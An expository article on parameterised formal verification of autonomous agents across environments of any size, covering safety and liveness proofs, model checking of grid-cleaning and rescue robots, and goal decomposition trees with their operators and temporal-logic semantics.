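# Verifying autonomous agents in environments of any size

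## What it means to verify an agent for every environment size

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system meets its requirements in every situation that its description allows, whereas testing checks only some of those situations. For an autonomous agent, such as a robot that clears garbage from a floor or a program that moves through a computer network, the situations include every environment where it may be used. An agent that clears a grid of 5 × 5 cells may fail on one of 4 × 6, and the number of possible grids is unlimited. Parameterised verification means showing that the agent meets its requirements on all of them.

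### Agents, states and runs

Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in *COMP310 MultiAgent Systems*, define an agent as a computer system that is situated in an environment and acts there on its own to meet the objectives people have delegated to it. The environment is everything outside the agent that matters to the task, such as cells, walls and pieces of garbage. A state describes everything that can change, as it is at one moment. For a single robot, Rubin (2015), in *Parameterised Verification of Autonomous Mobile-Agents in Static but Unknown Environments*, needs only the robot's position and the internal state of its program, because his robots cannot alter their surroundings. For a robot that picks up garbage, the state must also record which cells are still dirty.

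An action turns one state into another. Its precondition is a formula that must be true for the action to be possible, and its postcondition is a formula that is true once the action has ended. In a row of cells numbered 0 to n, with the agent in cell x, the action "step right" has the precondition x < n, since there must be a cell to step into, and the postcondition x′ = x + 1, where x′ is the agent's new position. As the agent keeps acting, it produces a run, which Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl write in *Multiagent Systems* as an alternating sequence of states and actions, starting with a state. One agent usually has many possible runs, if only because it can start in different cells.

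A specification states exactly which runs are acceptable. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property if all its runs are in the set. They treat a run that ends as infinite by repeating its last state forever. Any run outside the set is a counterexample, however rarely it would occur in practice.

A safety property rules out some bad event, such as a collision. If the event happens, it happens at an identifiable point in the run and can't be undone later. A liveness property requires some good event, such as arrival at a target, but sets no deadline. The agent may still arrive however long it has wandered, so the steps taken so far can never refute the property alone. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. For example, "the agent arrives within ten steps" is violated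 once ten steps pass without arrival. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, as they define the term, is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. This is useful because the two parts need different methods of proof.

### One corridor and all corridors

An agent stands in cell x of a corridor whose cells are numbered 0 to n, and its target is cell t. It can sense which direction the target is in. Its program tells it to step right if x < t, step left if x > t, and stop if x = t. The specification requires that the agent never try to step through an end wall (safety) and that it reach t (liveness).

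When n = 5, the corridor has six cells. The agent and the target can each be in any of them, which makes 36 pairs of positions. A checking program can run the agent from each pair and record whether it reaches the target and whether it ever hits a wall. This is a very small example of model checking, in which an algorithm explores all states or runs of a model to decide whether a property holds. For this corridor, the check proves that the agent always reaches the target and never hits a wall.

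For n = 6 the checker has 49 pairs to go through, and for n = 100 it has 10,201. A computer does that in no time. But wherever the checker stops, longer corridors remain. Compare the two claims:

- For n = 5: for every x and t from 0 to 5, an agent that starts in cell x reaches cell t.
- For the family: for every n, and for every x and t from 0 to n, an agent that starts in cell x reaches cell t.

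They differ by one quantifier, the phrase "for every n".

An *instance* is one fully specified environment, such as the corridor with n = 5 and t = 2. A *parameter* is a quantity that the description leaves open, such as n or t in the family of corridors. Rubin states the ordinary and parameterised verification problems for robots on graphs, where a graph is a set of places joined by links. The ordinary problem is to decide whether given robots solve a given task on one given graph. The parameterised problem is to decide whether they solve it on every graph in a class, which is usually infinite. Rubin points out that this amounts to a separate model-checking problem for each graph in the class or, equivalently, to a single one with infinitely many states.

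A few lines of arithmetic prove that the agent reaches its target in every corridor, which checking corridors one at a time could not do. Let d = |x − t| be the distance to the target, and suppose the agent has not arrived, so d > 0. If x < t, the agent steps right and the new distance is t − (x + 1) = d − 1. If x > t, it steps left and the new distance is (x − 1) − t, which is also d − 1. The distance is a whole number that falls by one at each step, so after exactly d steps it is zero and the agent is at the target. The proof does not depend on the value of n, so it covers the 36 pairs for n = 5 and every pair in every other corridor.

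The distance serves here as a *variant*, a quantity that falls on every pass of a loop and cannot fall forever, which proves that the loop ends. A quantity that goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on can keep falling forever, so it does not prove termination. Non-negative whole numbers cannot, and mathematicians call an ordering without endless descents well-founded. One pass of the corridor loop is a single step, but in a larger program a pass may contain many actions, and the variant need not fall with each one. Manna and Pnueli, in *Adequate Proof Principles for Invariance and Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, likewise give methods for liveness that do not require a decrease at each computation step.

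The safety part needs an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start and that every action preserves. The candidate is 0 ≤ x ≤ n, meaning that the agent is inside the corridor. It holds at the start by assumption. The agent steps right only when x < t, and t ≤ n, so x < n. This satisfies the step's precondition and ensures that the new position, x + 1, is at most n. A symmetric argument covers steps to the left. Since no action can break the invariant, it holds in every state of every run, and the agent never walks into a wall. This time n does appear in the proof, but only as a symbol, and the proof uses only the fact that the target lies inside the corridor.

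Someone had to think of |x − t|. The arithmetic that follows is routine enough for a machine.

Checking a good number of short corridors and trusting that the long ones behave alike would have been reasonable for this program, but it is not reliable for every program. Suppose another agent cannot sense the direction of the target and recognises it only when standing on it. It walks left to the wall, then takes at most five steps to the right, and stops wherever it meets the target. In corridors with n from 0 to 5 there are 91 pairs of position and target, and the agent succeeds from all of them. For n = 6 it fails from six of the 49 pairs, because when the target is in cell 6 and the agent starts anywhere else, it ends up in cell 5. If the limit were a thousand steps, the first failure would come at n = 1,001. No finite list of checked corridors can therefore settle the question for every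 possible program. Anyone attempting a proof would find the fault at once, because the proof would need the claim that five steps from cell 0 are enough to reach every cell, which is true only if n ≤ 5.

### Why the designer does not know the environment

If the designer knew that the corridor had six cells, it would be sensible to write five steps into the program. More generally, Aminof, Murano and colleagues (2015) point out in *Verification of Asynchronous Mobile-Robots in Partially-Known Environments* that when the graph is given, a designer can tailor the robots to its exact structure, including its size. They study robots that have only partial information, for instance that they are on a ring of unknown size.

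Rubin's practical cases include software that explores a hostile computer network and physical robots that have to meet in a place no human can reach. Aminof, Murano and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of agent navigation in partially-known environments*, add a more everyday case, a physical agent designed for many different spaces and tailored to none of them. A household robot would be an example. No single environment is mysterious here, but there are many, and the same program has to run in all of them.

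*Automatic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems in Parameterised Grid-Environments* (Aminof, Murano and colleagues, 2016) illustrates partial knowledge with a walk through Manhattan. A visitor at Grand Central Station wants to reach Carnegie Hall and has a crude map. The map shows relative positions but no distances: Times Square is west of Grand Central, the Museum of Modern Art is north of some point between them, and Carnegie Hall is north of the museum. The visitor can still follow instructions of the form "walk east until you reach landmark X". A general method built from such instructions always succeeds only if it works in every city that fits the map, and there may be infinitely many.

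In all these cases, quantifying over a class of environments makes up for the missing information, because an agent that solves its task in every member of the class does not need to find out which one it is in. A proof for one class may not apply outside it. For instance, a proof for all corridors does not apply to a building where the corridor forks. But if the class is too wide, the task may be impossible for any agent. Rubin recalls, for example, that in a popular model of mobile robots, no robot can keep exploring every graph for ever. One can if an algorithm first colours the places of each graph with three colours, but this requires a designer who may mark the environment.

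### Size, layout and the number of agents

Researchers use "parameterised" for different problems, depending on what they leave unspecified. For agents that move, it helps to distinguish three parameters.

*Size* is the extent of the environment: n for the corridor, width and height for a grid.

*Layout* is the arrangement of things in an environment, such as targets, obstacles and garbage. Environments of the same size can have different layouts. On a 5 × 5 grid, two pieces of garbage in different cells can lie in 300 different ways, and verifying an agent on one of those arrangements does not verify it on the other 299. For a fixed size, the number of such arrangements is finite, so a checker can go through them all. Aminof and colleagues, in the 2016 paper, treat the length of the grid and the corners of each rectangular obstacle as separate variables, and use a formula over these variables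 to pick out the environments of interest. The formula may allow a single size, a finite set of sizes or infinitely many. One of their examples is a family of "race-tracks", which are square grids of length at least 10 with one rectangular block inside that does not touch the outer boundary. Size and layout both vary within this family, while the number of blocks is fixed at one.

*The number of agents* is a separate parameter from environment size, and in much of the literature it is the only parameter. *Synthesizing safe coalition strategies* (2020), for example, defines *parameterized verification* as the verification of systems with an arbitrary number of agents, and the definition does not mention the environment. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) divides earlier models into those with arbitrarily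 many agents in a fixed environment and those with a fixed number of agents in environments of arbitrary size. The paper's own problem also begins "for all n", but n is the number of copies of an agent. In its running example, a colony whose members take turns at guard duty, the environment has a single state that never changes.

A result about one of these parameters does not carry over to another. For example, two of the corridor agents can get stuck if they share a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. One starts in cell 1 with its target in cell 4, and the other starts in cell 3 with its target in cell 0. Once the first steps into cell 2, each blocks the other forever. The proof for a single agent was correct for every n, but it does not cover two agents, because a step now also requires the next cell to be free, and the distance to the target stops falling when it isn't. Adding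 agents can also help. Kouvaros and colleagues mention foraging protocols for robot swarms, which work only once enough robots are present, so a protocol that succeeds with many robots would fail a check with very few.

### Three routes to an answer

Checking instances is the most direct method. It takes little ingenuity once someone has built the model, and when the agent fails, the checker can produce the run that went wrong. It was also a common choice. Half of the papers on verifying robot protocols that Rubin surveyed in 2015 treated only small values of the parameters. A finite check can even cover an infinite family when a theorem supplies a *cutoff*, a size such that a property proved up to that size must hold at every size. *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems* pursues this idea for the number of agents. No single cutoff on the length of a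 corridor works for all programs, as shown by the agent that takes at most five steps and its variants with larger limits.

A person can also work with software to prove the property for all values of the parameters, as with |x − t|. The person supplies the ideas and the software handles the formulas. *Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees* (Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini, 2008) organises such proofs around a tree of the agent's goals. The tree generates *proof obligations*, formulas that someone must prove before the agent counts as verified. *Specifying, Verifying and Implementing a MAS* (Mermet, Simon and colleagues, 2007) applies the method to two robots that clean up garbage on Mars. Methods that rely on human help are typically sound but incomplete. A finished proof can be trusted, but failure to find one may mean that the agent is faulty or only that nobody has yet found the right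 invariant.

An algorithm can also verify the agent on the whole family of environments. It takes the agent's program, the task and a finite description of the class, such as "all corridors", and answers yes or no, so nobody has to invent a variant. Rubin gave such an algorithm for a single robot on classes that include lines, rings and trees, but not the class of all grids. No algorithm can always give the right answer for robots that can count their steps on a grid, so full automation requires limits on what the agent can do or where it can go.

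## Model checking one grid at a time

A checking program could try all 36 pairs of positions in the six-cell corridor. A robot is harder to check if it keeps a list of beliefs, shares the floor with another robot and sometimes fails to grip what it reaches for. It then has many possible runs from each starting position, and some may go on forever. Model checkers can still cover all of these runs as long as the number of states is finite.

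### From a program to a verdict

The checker works on a transition system, which is a set of states with a link from each state to every state that a single step can reach. Each state records what the agent believes, where it is in its program, and what is true of the environment. A state has several outgoing links when several things can happen next. If a gripper may miss, one link leads to a state where the robot holds the garbage and another to a state where the garbage is still on the floor. If two robots work at their own speeds, the state has a link for each robot that might act first. Someone has to write a model of the environment, because the agent's program does not determine what happens when the gripper closes.

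Model checking expresses the property as a formula in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The formula □p means that p is true now and in every later state, and ◇p means that p is true now or in some later state. For the corridor agent, safety is □(0 ≤ x ≤ n) and liveness is ◇(x = t). The operators can be combined, so □(p ⇒ ◇q) means that whenever p is true, q is true then or later. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula is true or false of a single run, and a system satisfies the formula if all its runs do.

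The checker then searches the transition system from the initial states. It stores every state it reaches so that it never explores the same one twice, and with finitely many states the search must end even if the runs don't. To refute the safety formula, it only has to reach one state where x is out of range. Liveness takes more work, because no single state can refute it. An endless run through finitely many states must revisit a state, so if the agent can miss its target forever, it can do so by repeating a loop, and the checker looks for such a loop. Spin, a well-known model checker, handles both kinds of property by building a small state machine that accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula, then exploring this machine and the system side by side.

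If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds in every run of the model. Otherwise the checker prints a counterexample. For the corridor agent that can take at most five steps to the right, one counterexample is the run in which the target is in cell 6 and the agent stops in cell 5.

### Two robots on 25 cells

In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* (2006), Bordini, Fisher and colleagues applied this method to the two cleaning robots that Mermet and colleagues later studied. The paper is an overview of a study first presented at a workshop in 2003. One robot, r1, searches a grid for garbage. When it finds a piece, it picks it up, takes it to the other robot, r2, and drops it there. It then returns to the cell where it found the piece and resumes the search. Robot r2 stands at an incinerator and burns the garbage that r1 brings. r1's gripper can miss, but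 never more than twice for the same piece.

The robots' programs are written in AgentSpeak, a language for agents with beliefs, goals and plans. Each plan has a trigger, a context and a body, and the agent carries out the body when the trigger occurs and its beliefs satisfy the context. Robot r1 has nine plans. The first is triggered when r1 notices that it is in a new position. If r1 is searching and there is no garbage in the cell, it performs next(slot), which takes it to the next cell. Robot r2 has a single plan, which is to burn any garbage it senses in its cell.

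An AgentSpeak agent could accumulate beliefs and unfinished plans without limit, which would make the number of states infinite. Bordini and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, AgentSpeak(F), in which the user limits the numbers of beliefs, pending events, active plans and waiting messages. If an agent exceeds a limit in the Spin version, verification stops with an error, so the user knows when a limit is too low to cover all of the agent's behaviour.

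Their software translates the agents into Promela, the input language of Spin, or into Java, for the checker Java PathFinder (JPF). They wrote the environment by hand, once for each tool, as a 5 × 5 matrix with r2 at (2, 2). The model places two pieces of garbage at random. The model checker treats every placement as a possible start, so one search covers them all. The formulas can refer to what a robot believes, desires or intends. For example, the software turns "r1 believes p" into a test of whether p is in r1's list of beliefs.

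They checked six properties:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Whenever r1 believes that there is garbage in its cell, there is garbage in r2's cell then or later. | Fails |
| 2. Whenever r1 is in r2's cell and about to drop garbage, it desires then or later to go back. | Holds |
| 3. At some point r1 intends to take garbage to r2, and then or later it drops garbage. | Holds |
| 4. At some point r1 intends to continue its check and believes that it is checking cells. | Holds |
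| 5. Whenever r1 desires to continue its check, it moves on to the next cell sooner or later. | Holds |
| 6. Whenever r1 is about to move on to the next cell, it is not in r2's cell and believes that it is checking cells. | Holds |

The first property had looked correct, but it fails when r1 drops the last piece of garbage and r2 burns it before r1 has updated its beliefs. For a moment r1 still believes that there is garbage in its cell, but no garbage will ever lie in r2's cell again. The robots behave correctly here, so the error is in the requirement.

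The checker also caught a fault in an earlier version of the program. The plan for reacting to garbage had an empty context, so r1 reacted to any garbage it passed, even while carrying another piece to r2. The fault occurs only when a second piece lies on r1's way to r2, and an exhaustive search over placements is certain to include that case.

However, none of the six properties requires the grid to end up clean. Properties 3 and 4 would be false on a grid without garbage, since r1 would never form the intentions they mention. The results therefore depend on the number of pieces of garbage as well as the size of the grid.

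Bordini and colleagues give statistics for property 4:

| | Spin | JPF |
|---|---|---|
| Two pieces anywhere: states | 333,413 | 236,946 |
| Two pieces anywhere: memory | 210.51 MB | 366.68 MB |
| Two pieces anywhere: time | 65.78 s | 18 h 49 min 16 s |
| Two pieces at (1, 1) and (3, 3): time | 5.25 s | 76.63 s |

JPF took about a thousand times as long as Spin on the full problem. It executes compiled Java code, whereas Spin works on a more abstract model. Bordini and colleagues used an old version of JPF and expected a specialised one to be at least ten times faster. There are 276 ways to put two pieces in different cells other than r2's. Spin searched all these placements together in 66 seconds, whereas separate checks at 5.25 seconds each would take 24 minutes. For JPF, separate checks would take just under six hours by the same estimate, less than a third of the time the combined search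 took.

### Checking the code that will run

None of this checking required anyone to invent a variant or an invariant, and a checker can even run on the agent's real code. Translating an agent into Promela produces a second program, and a guarantee about that program applies to the original only if the translation is faithful. *Program model checking* avoids the translation by exploring all executions of the actual program. JPF does this for Java with a special virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in an execution and take another branch. Agent JPF (AJPF) extends JPF to agent languages whose interpreters are written in Java, such as Gwendolen, another language of beliefs, goals and plans.

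Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, used AJPF on a Gwendolen robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors. Whenever the robot reads its sensors, the checker tries both possible results, a person in the cell or no person, rather than relying on a detailed model of the building. The results hold however the world behaves, but they concern only the robot's beliefs and choices. For example, they verified that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes, for each cell of the grid, that it has been there.

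To get from what the robot believes to what is true, they added assumptions as explicit formulas. If the sensors are right, the motors work and the person stays still, the robot actually finds the person. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person might always be somewhere else when the robot arrives.

AJPF's property language has no quantifiers, so a formula about each cell has to list the cells one by one. Dennis and colleagues used a 3 × 3 grid, and their formula joins nine statements, from "eventually believes it is at (0, 0)" to "eventually believes it is at (2, 2)". The grid's size is fixed in both the property and the model, so a 4 × 4 grid would need a different formula with sixteen statements and another run of the checker.

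Their second case was a program for controlling satellites in formation, which its developers had not written with verification in mind. The developers had already tested it in simulation, with a "gremlin" agent that caused hardware failures, and on physical test equipment. Model checking still found situations that the program did not handle. In one, a report of a broken thruster arrives after the satellite has aborted its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster that the agent has repaired reports a fault again. Both depend on information changing at an inconvenient moment, which testers can easily miss. Dennis and colleagues added plans to handle them.

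Running times rose quickly with the number of possible failures. With no thruster failures, checking a single satellite agent covered 33 states and took ten seconds. When any of the three thrusters could fail, checking one property covered 16,609 states and took 1 hour 18 minutes. A stronger property, that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, needs assumptions about the repair of each thruster. With assumptions for all three thrusters, the state machine for the formula became too large to build in reasonable time, so Dennis and colleagues checked this property only for failures of one thruster.

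For systems of several agents, they keep the searches small by checking each agent separately against all the messages it might receive, then combining the results by logical deduction. In the rescue example, one check shows that the searching robot reports any person it finds, and another shows that a lifting robot frees the person once it receives a report. If messages always arrive, the two results imply that the lifter will eventually believe the person is free.

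### Larger instances

AJPF is slow mainly because it has to execute the program along every path to discover the states. One remedy is to generate the states once and pass them to a faster checker. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) does this for vGOAL, a language for specifying the decisions of autonomous systems. The paper's translator builds the complete transition system from a vGOAL specification and writes it out for NuSMV, which checks properties of branching futures, or for Storm, which also handles probabilities.

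Their test case is a warehouse in which three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off station and must reserve locations to avoid collisions. With one identical delivery per robot, the system had 1,799 states. The translator took 90 seconds to generate them, and NuSMV checked two properties in 1.7 seconds. With three deliveries per robot, in a mixture of the two kinds, the system had 45,743 states, which took almost seven hours to generate and 24 minutes to check. The number of states grew 25-fold and the time to generate them 277-fold, though only the lists of deliveries had grown and the warehouse layout and number of robots were the same.

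Yang and Holvoet therefore also offer a quicker search for errors. It checks each robot alone, then all the robots together for every combination in which each has one delivery. They prove that if this search finds an error, the full specification is faulty. The converse does not hold, so even if the search finds nothing, three robots with long lists of deliveries might still get in each other's way.

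The size of the environment can also make model checking run out of memory. In *Decomposing the model-checking of mobile robotics actions on a grid*, Saddem-Yagoubi, Naud and colleagues (2017) consider a farm robot that crosses a field from west to east. It can move east, north or south, but may not enter any cell twice. Each cell requires one of three actions, A, B or C, and only some orders are allowed. For example, the robot may perform B after A, but not C after A. The model checker must verify that the robot can get from every cell on the western edge to every cell on the eastern edge. Because the robot may not revisit cells, every state must record which cells it has already used. In preliminary tests with the model checker UPPAAL, verification could require more than 8 GB of memory on a grid of only 4 × 32 cells.

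They solve this by cutting the grid into a western and an eastern part that share one column. The checker looks for a cell in this column that the robot can reach from every starting cell in the west and from which it can reach every exit in the east. If there is one, routes through the two parts can be joined there. However, a route through the western part may already have used a cell in the shared column that the eastern part needs, so the method keeps track of these cells and begins with routes that touch the column only once.

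In a worked example on a 4 × 8 grid, the robot cannot reach any single cell of the shared column from all four starting cells by such routes. When it may use two neighbouring cells of the column, it can reach both middle cells from every starting cell, but only the lower one leads to all four exits. That one cell is enough to establish the property for the whole grid. If no single cell works, the method tries to combine several.

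Bordini and colleagues use another reduction, *slicing*, which removes parts of an agent's program that cannot affect the property being checked. Like the subgrids, slicing reduces the computation needed to check an instance, but the result still applies only to that instance. For the farm robot, an instance is one grid with one assignment of actions to cells.

### An error that no 5 × 5 check can find

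A finite check covers very little of the family, as the cleaning robots show. Excluding r2's cell, a 5 × 5 grid has 24 cells, so two pieces of garbage can lie in different cells in 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 ways. If there can be any number of pieces, with at most one per cell, each cell is either dirty or clean, which gives 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 layouts. The 276 placements are about one in 61,000 of these. A 10 × 10 grid, again excluding r2's cell, has 2⁹⁹ layouts, or about 6 × 10²⁹. A computer checking a billion layouts per second would need 20 trillion years to check them all.

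These figures somewhat overstate the difficulty, because a checker does not always have to check layouts one by one. Different layouts can lead to the same later states, as probably happened in the Spin experiment, and *symbolic* model checkers can represent very large sets of states with compact formulas. A programmer might also argue that r1 handles garbage one piece at a time, so a fault that needs three pieces is unlikely. But none of these shortcuts helps with a fault that depends on the size of the grid.

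Suppose a robot has to visit every cell of a grid. It starts in the top left corner, crosses the first row from left to right, steps down, crosses the second row from right to left, and continues in alternating directions. It should finish in the bottom right corner if the number of rows is odd and in the bottom left corner if it is even. Its programmer had a 5 × 5 grid in mind and wrote the rule "stop on reaching the bottom right corner".

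On a grid of five rows and five columns, the robot visits all 25 cells and stops. On a grid of four rows and six columns, it finishes the third row at the right-hand edge and steps down into the bottom right corner. It stops there, with five of the 24 cells unvisited. On any grid with h rows and w columns, where h is even, it visits (h − 1)w + 1 cells and misses the other w − 1, leaving any garbage in them uncollected.

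The fault does not depend on where the garbage lies, so checking every layout of a 5 × 5 grid would not reveal it. Checking larger grids may not reveal it either, because the robot also succeeds on 7 × 7, 9 × 9 and 101 × 101. A 4 × 4 grid exposes the fault after twelve steps, but the tester has to think of trying an even number of rows.

The plans that Bordini and colleagues wrote for r1 contain no such rule, because they do not specify the order in which it visits the cells. The hand-written environment determines that order when it carries out the action next(slot). Mermet and colleagues, who later proved the robots correct on grids of any size, had to make the order explicit and chose a sweep in alternating directions. They also had to decide what r1 does at the end of the grid, which the original description leaves open. They point out that a model checker needs a finished implementation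 of next(slot) before it can verify anything. Their own proof could begin with only the condition that next(slot) takes r1 to a cell it has never visited, other than r2's.

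## Describing an agent's behaviour as a tree of goals

The condition on next(slot) specifies what the action must achieve, but not how. Such a condition can define a goal, as a formula that is true exactly when the robot has achieved it. The rest of the robot's behaviour then relies only on the formula.

A goal decomposition tree (GDT) describes a whole agent as a tree of goals, with the agent's main goal at the root. Each goal has either an action that achieves it or an operator that joins simpler subgoals, for example by putting two of them in order. The designer draws up the tree before the agent runs, and the agent follows it without planning. Simon, Mermet and colleagues presented the model in *Specifying, validating and generating an agent behaviour using a Goal Decomposition Tree* (2005). Mermet and colleagues extended it in their 2007 study of the cleaning robots and gave it a formal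 semantics in their 2008 report.

### Variables and actions

The formulas in a tree are about variables. An agent's internal variables, such as a robot's own coordinates x and y, change only when that agent acts. Environment variables can also change when other agents act, or on their own. For the grid that the cleaning robots share, the 2008 report uses a single environment variable G, which assigns "dirty" or "clean" to every cell from xmin to xmax and from ymin to ymax. Because the bounds are symbols, the description is the same for a grid of any size.

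While an agent performs an action, nothing changes except through that action. Between two actions, the environment variables may take any values that satisfy the environment's invariant. A robot that has seen garbage in a cell therefore can't assume the garbage is still there a moment later, but it can rely on its own coordinates.

An action has a precondition and a postcondition, and it may fail. For failures, the designer adds a *guaranteed property on failure* (GPF), which states what is still known to be true afterwards. The report's example is a robot that tries to move one cell to the right when the next cell may be occupied:

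| moveRight | Formula |
|---|---|
| Precondition | x < xmax |
| Postcondition | x′ = x + 1 and y′ = y |
| GPF | x′ = x and y′ = y |

A plain x is the value before the action, and x′ is the value after it. The robot can attempt the move from any column except the rightmost, and if something blocks the way, it stays where it is. Without the GPF, a proof would have to allow for a failed move leaving the robot anywhere on the grid. A GPF can also record something the agent has learned. For instance, an agent that fails to open a closed door knows the door is locked.

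A tree also has two formulas that determine when an agent starts on it. The precondition must be true, and the *triggering context* must become true. For r2, the robot at the incinerator, the triggering context is that there is garbage in its cell, and the precondition is that it is not already holding any. The robot repeats its tree for each new piece, so the precondition must be true again when the tree ends.

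### Two ways to classify a goal

Every goal has a satisfaction condition. It can describe the final state alone, as in x = 5, or compare the states before and after, as in x′ = x + 1.

When a goal is *lazy*, the agent checks the satisfaction condition first and acts only if it is false. This suits the goal of being in column 5, since a robot that is already there has nothing to do. The goal of moving one column to the right can't be lazy, because its condition refers to a state that does not exist until the robot has acted.

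Sometimes the designer can choose whether to make a goal lazy. Mermet and colleagues give the example of lighting a candle with a match. If the goal is lazy, the agent first looks at the candle and strikes the match only if the candle is out, but the wind may rise during the check and prevent it from striking the match. If the goal is not lazy, the agent strikes the match at once and may waste it on a candle that is already burning. A non-lazy goal is sometimes easier to prove, because the proof of a lazy goal can't use facts about the environment from before the check once the check is done.

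A goal is *necessarily satisfiable* if the agent always achieves it by carrying out its action or decomposition. Suppose a robot has to move one cell up and one cell left, in either order. This goal is necessarily satisfiable if and only if both moves always succeed. The designer only needs to decide whether each action always achieves its goal, because the operators then determine whether each goal above the actions is necessarily satisfiable.

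Software can work out GPFs from the bottom of the tree upwards in the same way. For the move up and left, if a blocked robot stays where it is and gives up after the first failure, it can fail in its starting cell, the cell directly above or the cell directly to the left. The GPF of the whole goal is that the robot is in one of these three cells.

### The eight operators

| Operator | What the agent does | Parent goal is necessarily satisfiable if |
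|---|---|---|
| SeqAnd | Achieves two subgoals in a fixed order | both subgoals are |
| And | Achieves two subgoals in either order | both subgoals are |
| SeqOr | Tries one subgoal, and the other only if that fails | at least one subgoal is |
| Or | Like SeqOr, but may start with either | at least one subgoal is |
| SyncSeqAnd | Like SeqAnd, but locks chosen environment variables between the subgoals | both subgoals are |
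| SyncSeqOr | Like SeqOr, with the same kind of lock | at least one subgoal is |
| Case | Tests two conditions and tries a subgoal whose condition is true | each subgoal is when its condition is true |
| Iter | Repeats one subgoal until the parent goal is satisfied | the loop is proved to end |

SeqOr is useful when an agent has one method that uses few resources but may fail, and another that uses more but always works. If the first subgoal is necessarily satisfiable, the agent will never try the second, so the designer can remove it.

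**SeqAnd.** To photograph a place, a robot goes there and then takes the picture. If it fails to get there, it does not try to take the picture. It ends the decomposition and checks the parent goal's satisfaction condition, which may be true for another reason. For example, a robot may try to clean a cell by gripping the garbage and then carrying it away. If the grip fails because another robot has just taken the garbage, the cell is already clean. If both subgoals succeed, the agent treats the parent goal as achieved without checking, so someone has to prove that achieving the subgoals achieves the parent goal.

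**Case.** When the agent reaches a Case, at least one of the two conditions must be true. If both are true, the agent may choose either subgoal. If the chosen subgoal fails, the agent does not try the other. According to the rules in the companion paper to the 2008 report, by Mermet and colleagues, the decomposition then ends, and the agent can find the parent goal satisfied only if something else has achieved it. In the 2005 version, the agent had no choice, because it tested one condition and took the other branch if that condition was false.

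**Iter.** After every attempt at the subgoal, successful or not, the agent checks the parent's satisfaction condition and tries again if it is false. Failure of the subgoal therefore never makes the parent goal fail. The only risk is that the loop never ends, which the designer has to rule out by supplying a variant.

*Implanter des comportements d'agents prouvés via des automates* (Flouret, Simon and Mermet, 2005) combines Iter with SyncSeqAnd to let a predator enter a neighbouring cell that another agent may occupy. The predator first makes sure the cell is free, then moves in. The first subgoal is lazy, so the predator attacks only if it finds the cell occupied. A lock keeps the cell free until the predator has moved. If an attack fails, the whole attempt fails, and Iter makes the predator try again. Iter is needed only for these retries, because one successful attempt achieves the goal.

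The 2005 papers required that a failed attempt leave the agent no further from its goal than before, which would allow a predator to fail forever. The stricter proof rules of 2007 and 2008 require the variant to fall after failed attempts too. A predator could satisfy them only if the number of failed attacks were limited, as r1's gripper is limited to three attempts.

### Reaching a cell on a grid

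The 2008 report gives a small tree for the goal of reaching a target cell that does not move. The agent has four internal variables, x and y for its own position and xt and yt for the target's. The horizontal distance is dx = |x − xt| and the vertical distance is dy = |y − yt|. The report does not define the overall distance d, but here it can be dx + dy, which is also the variant the report suggests.

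| Goal | Satisfaction condition | How the agent achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| reach | x = xt and y = yt | Iter: repeat *move* |
| move | d′ < d | Case: *h-move* if x ≠ xt, *v-move* if y ≠ yt |
| h-move | dx′ < dx | Action h-moveOneCell |
| v-move | dy′ < dy | Action v-moveOneCell |

The action h-moveOneCell has the precondition x ≠ xt and the postcondition dx′ = dx − 1. The vertical action is the same with y in place of x. All four goals are necessarily satisfiable, and only the root is lazy.

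Suppose the agent is at (1, 1) and the target is (3, 2). The agent checks the root and finds it unsatisfied, so it starts on *move*. Both conditions of the Case are true, so it may choose either direction. If it goes horizontally, it arrives at (2, 1), checks the root and starts on *move* again. If it now goes vertically, it arrives at (2, 2). Only x ≠ xt is still true, so it moves horizontally to (3, 2), where the root is satisfied and the loop ends. There are three routes, depending on when the agent makes its one vertical move, and each takes three moves.

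The Case always has a true condition, because the agent starts on *move* only when it is not at the target, that is, when x ≠ xt or y ≠ yt. This formula is part of the *context* of *move*, which is what is known to be true when the agent starts on the goal. Software can work out contexts from the root downwards, so the designer does not have to write them.

In the report, the postcondition of h-moveOneCell omits y′ = y, which a complete description would have to include. A horizontal step reduces d only if it leaves y unchanged, and the postcondition of moveRight includes y′ = y for this reason.

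This tree doesn't contain a grid size, so the same four goals describe the agent on a 5 × 5 grid and on one with a thousand rows, with any starting cell and any target. The tree doesn't need to include walls either, since a step towards a target inside a rectangular grid can't leave the grid. If obstacles could block a move, the actions would need GPFs, and the agent might be stuck behind an obstacle forever.

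Leaving the environment's size open makes a single proof possible, but the behaviour can still be incorrect. For example, the sweeping robot's stopping rule, x = xmax and y = ymax (with rows numbered from the top), is faulty even though it specifies no particular grid size.

### What the tree means, step by step

Words such as "repeat" and "then" are not exact enough for a proof. They leave unclear whether the agent checks the root immediately after a move or one step later, when the environment may have changed. Mermet and colleagues settle such details with rules in linear temporal logic. The rules add the operator ○, where ○p means that p is true at the next instant. Instants follow the agent's own clock, which advances each time the agent performs an action or evaluates a formula.

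For each goal N, the rules use signals, which are variables that are true or false at each instant. The signal start(N) is true when the agent begins N, and end(N) when it finishes. At the end, either sat(N) or nonsat(N) is true, depending on whether the satisfaction condition holds. A signal is false unless some rule makes it true. When N is a non-lazy goal that SeqAnd splits into A and then B, there are five rules:

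- □(start(N) ⇒ start(A))
- □(sat(A) ⇒ ○start(B))
- □(nonsat(A) ⇒ ○end(N))
- □(sat(B) ⇒ (end(N) ∧ sat(N)))
- □(nonsat(B) ⇒ ○end(N))

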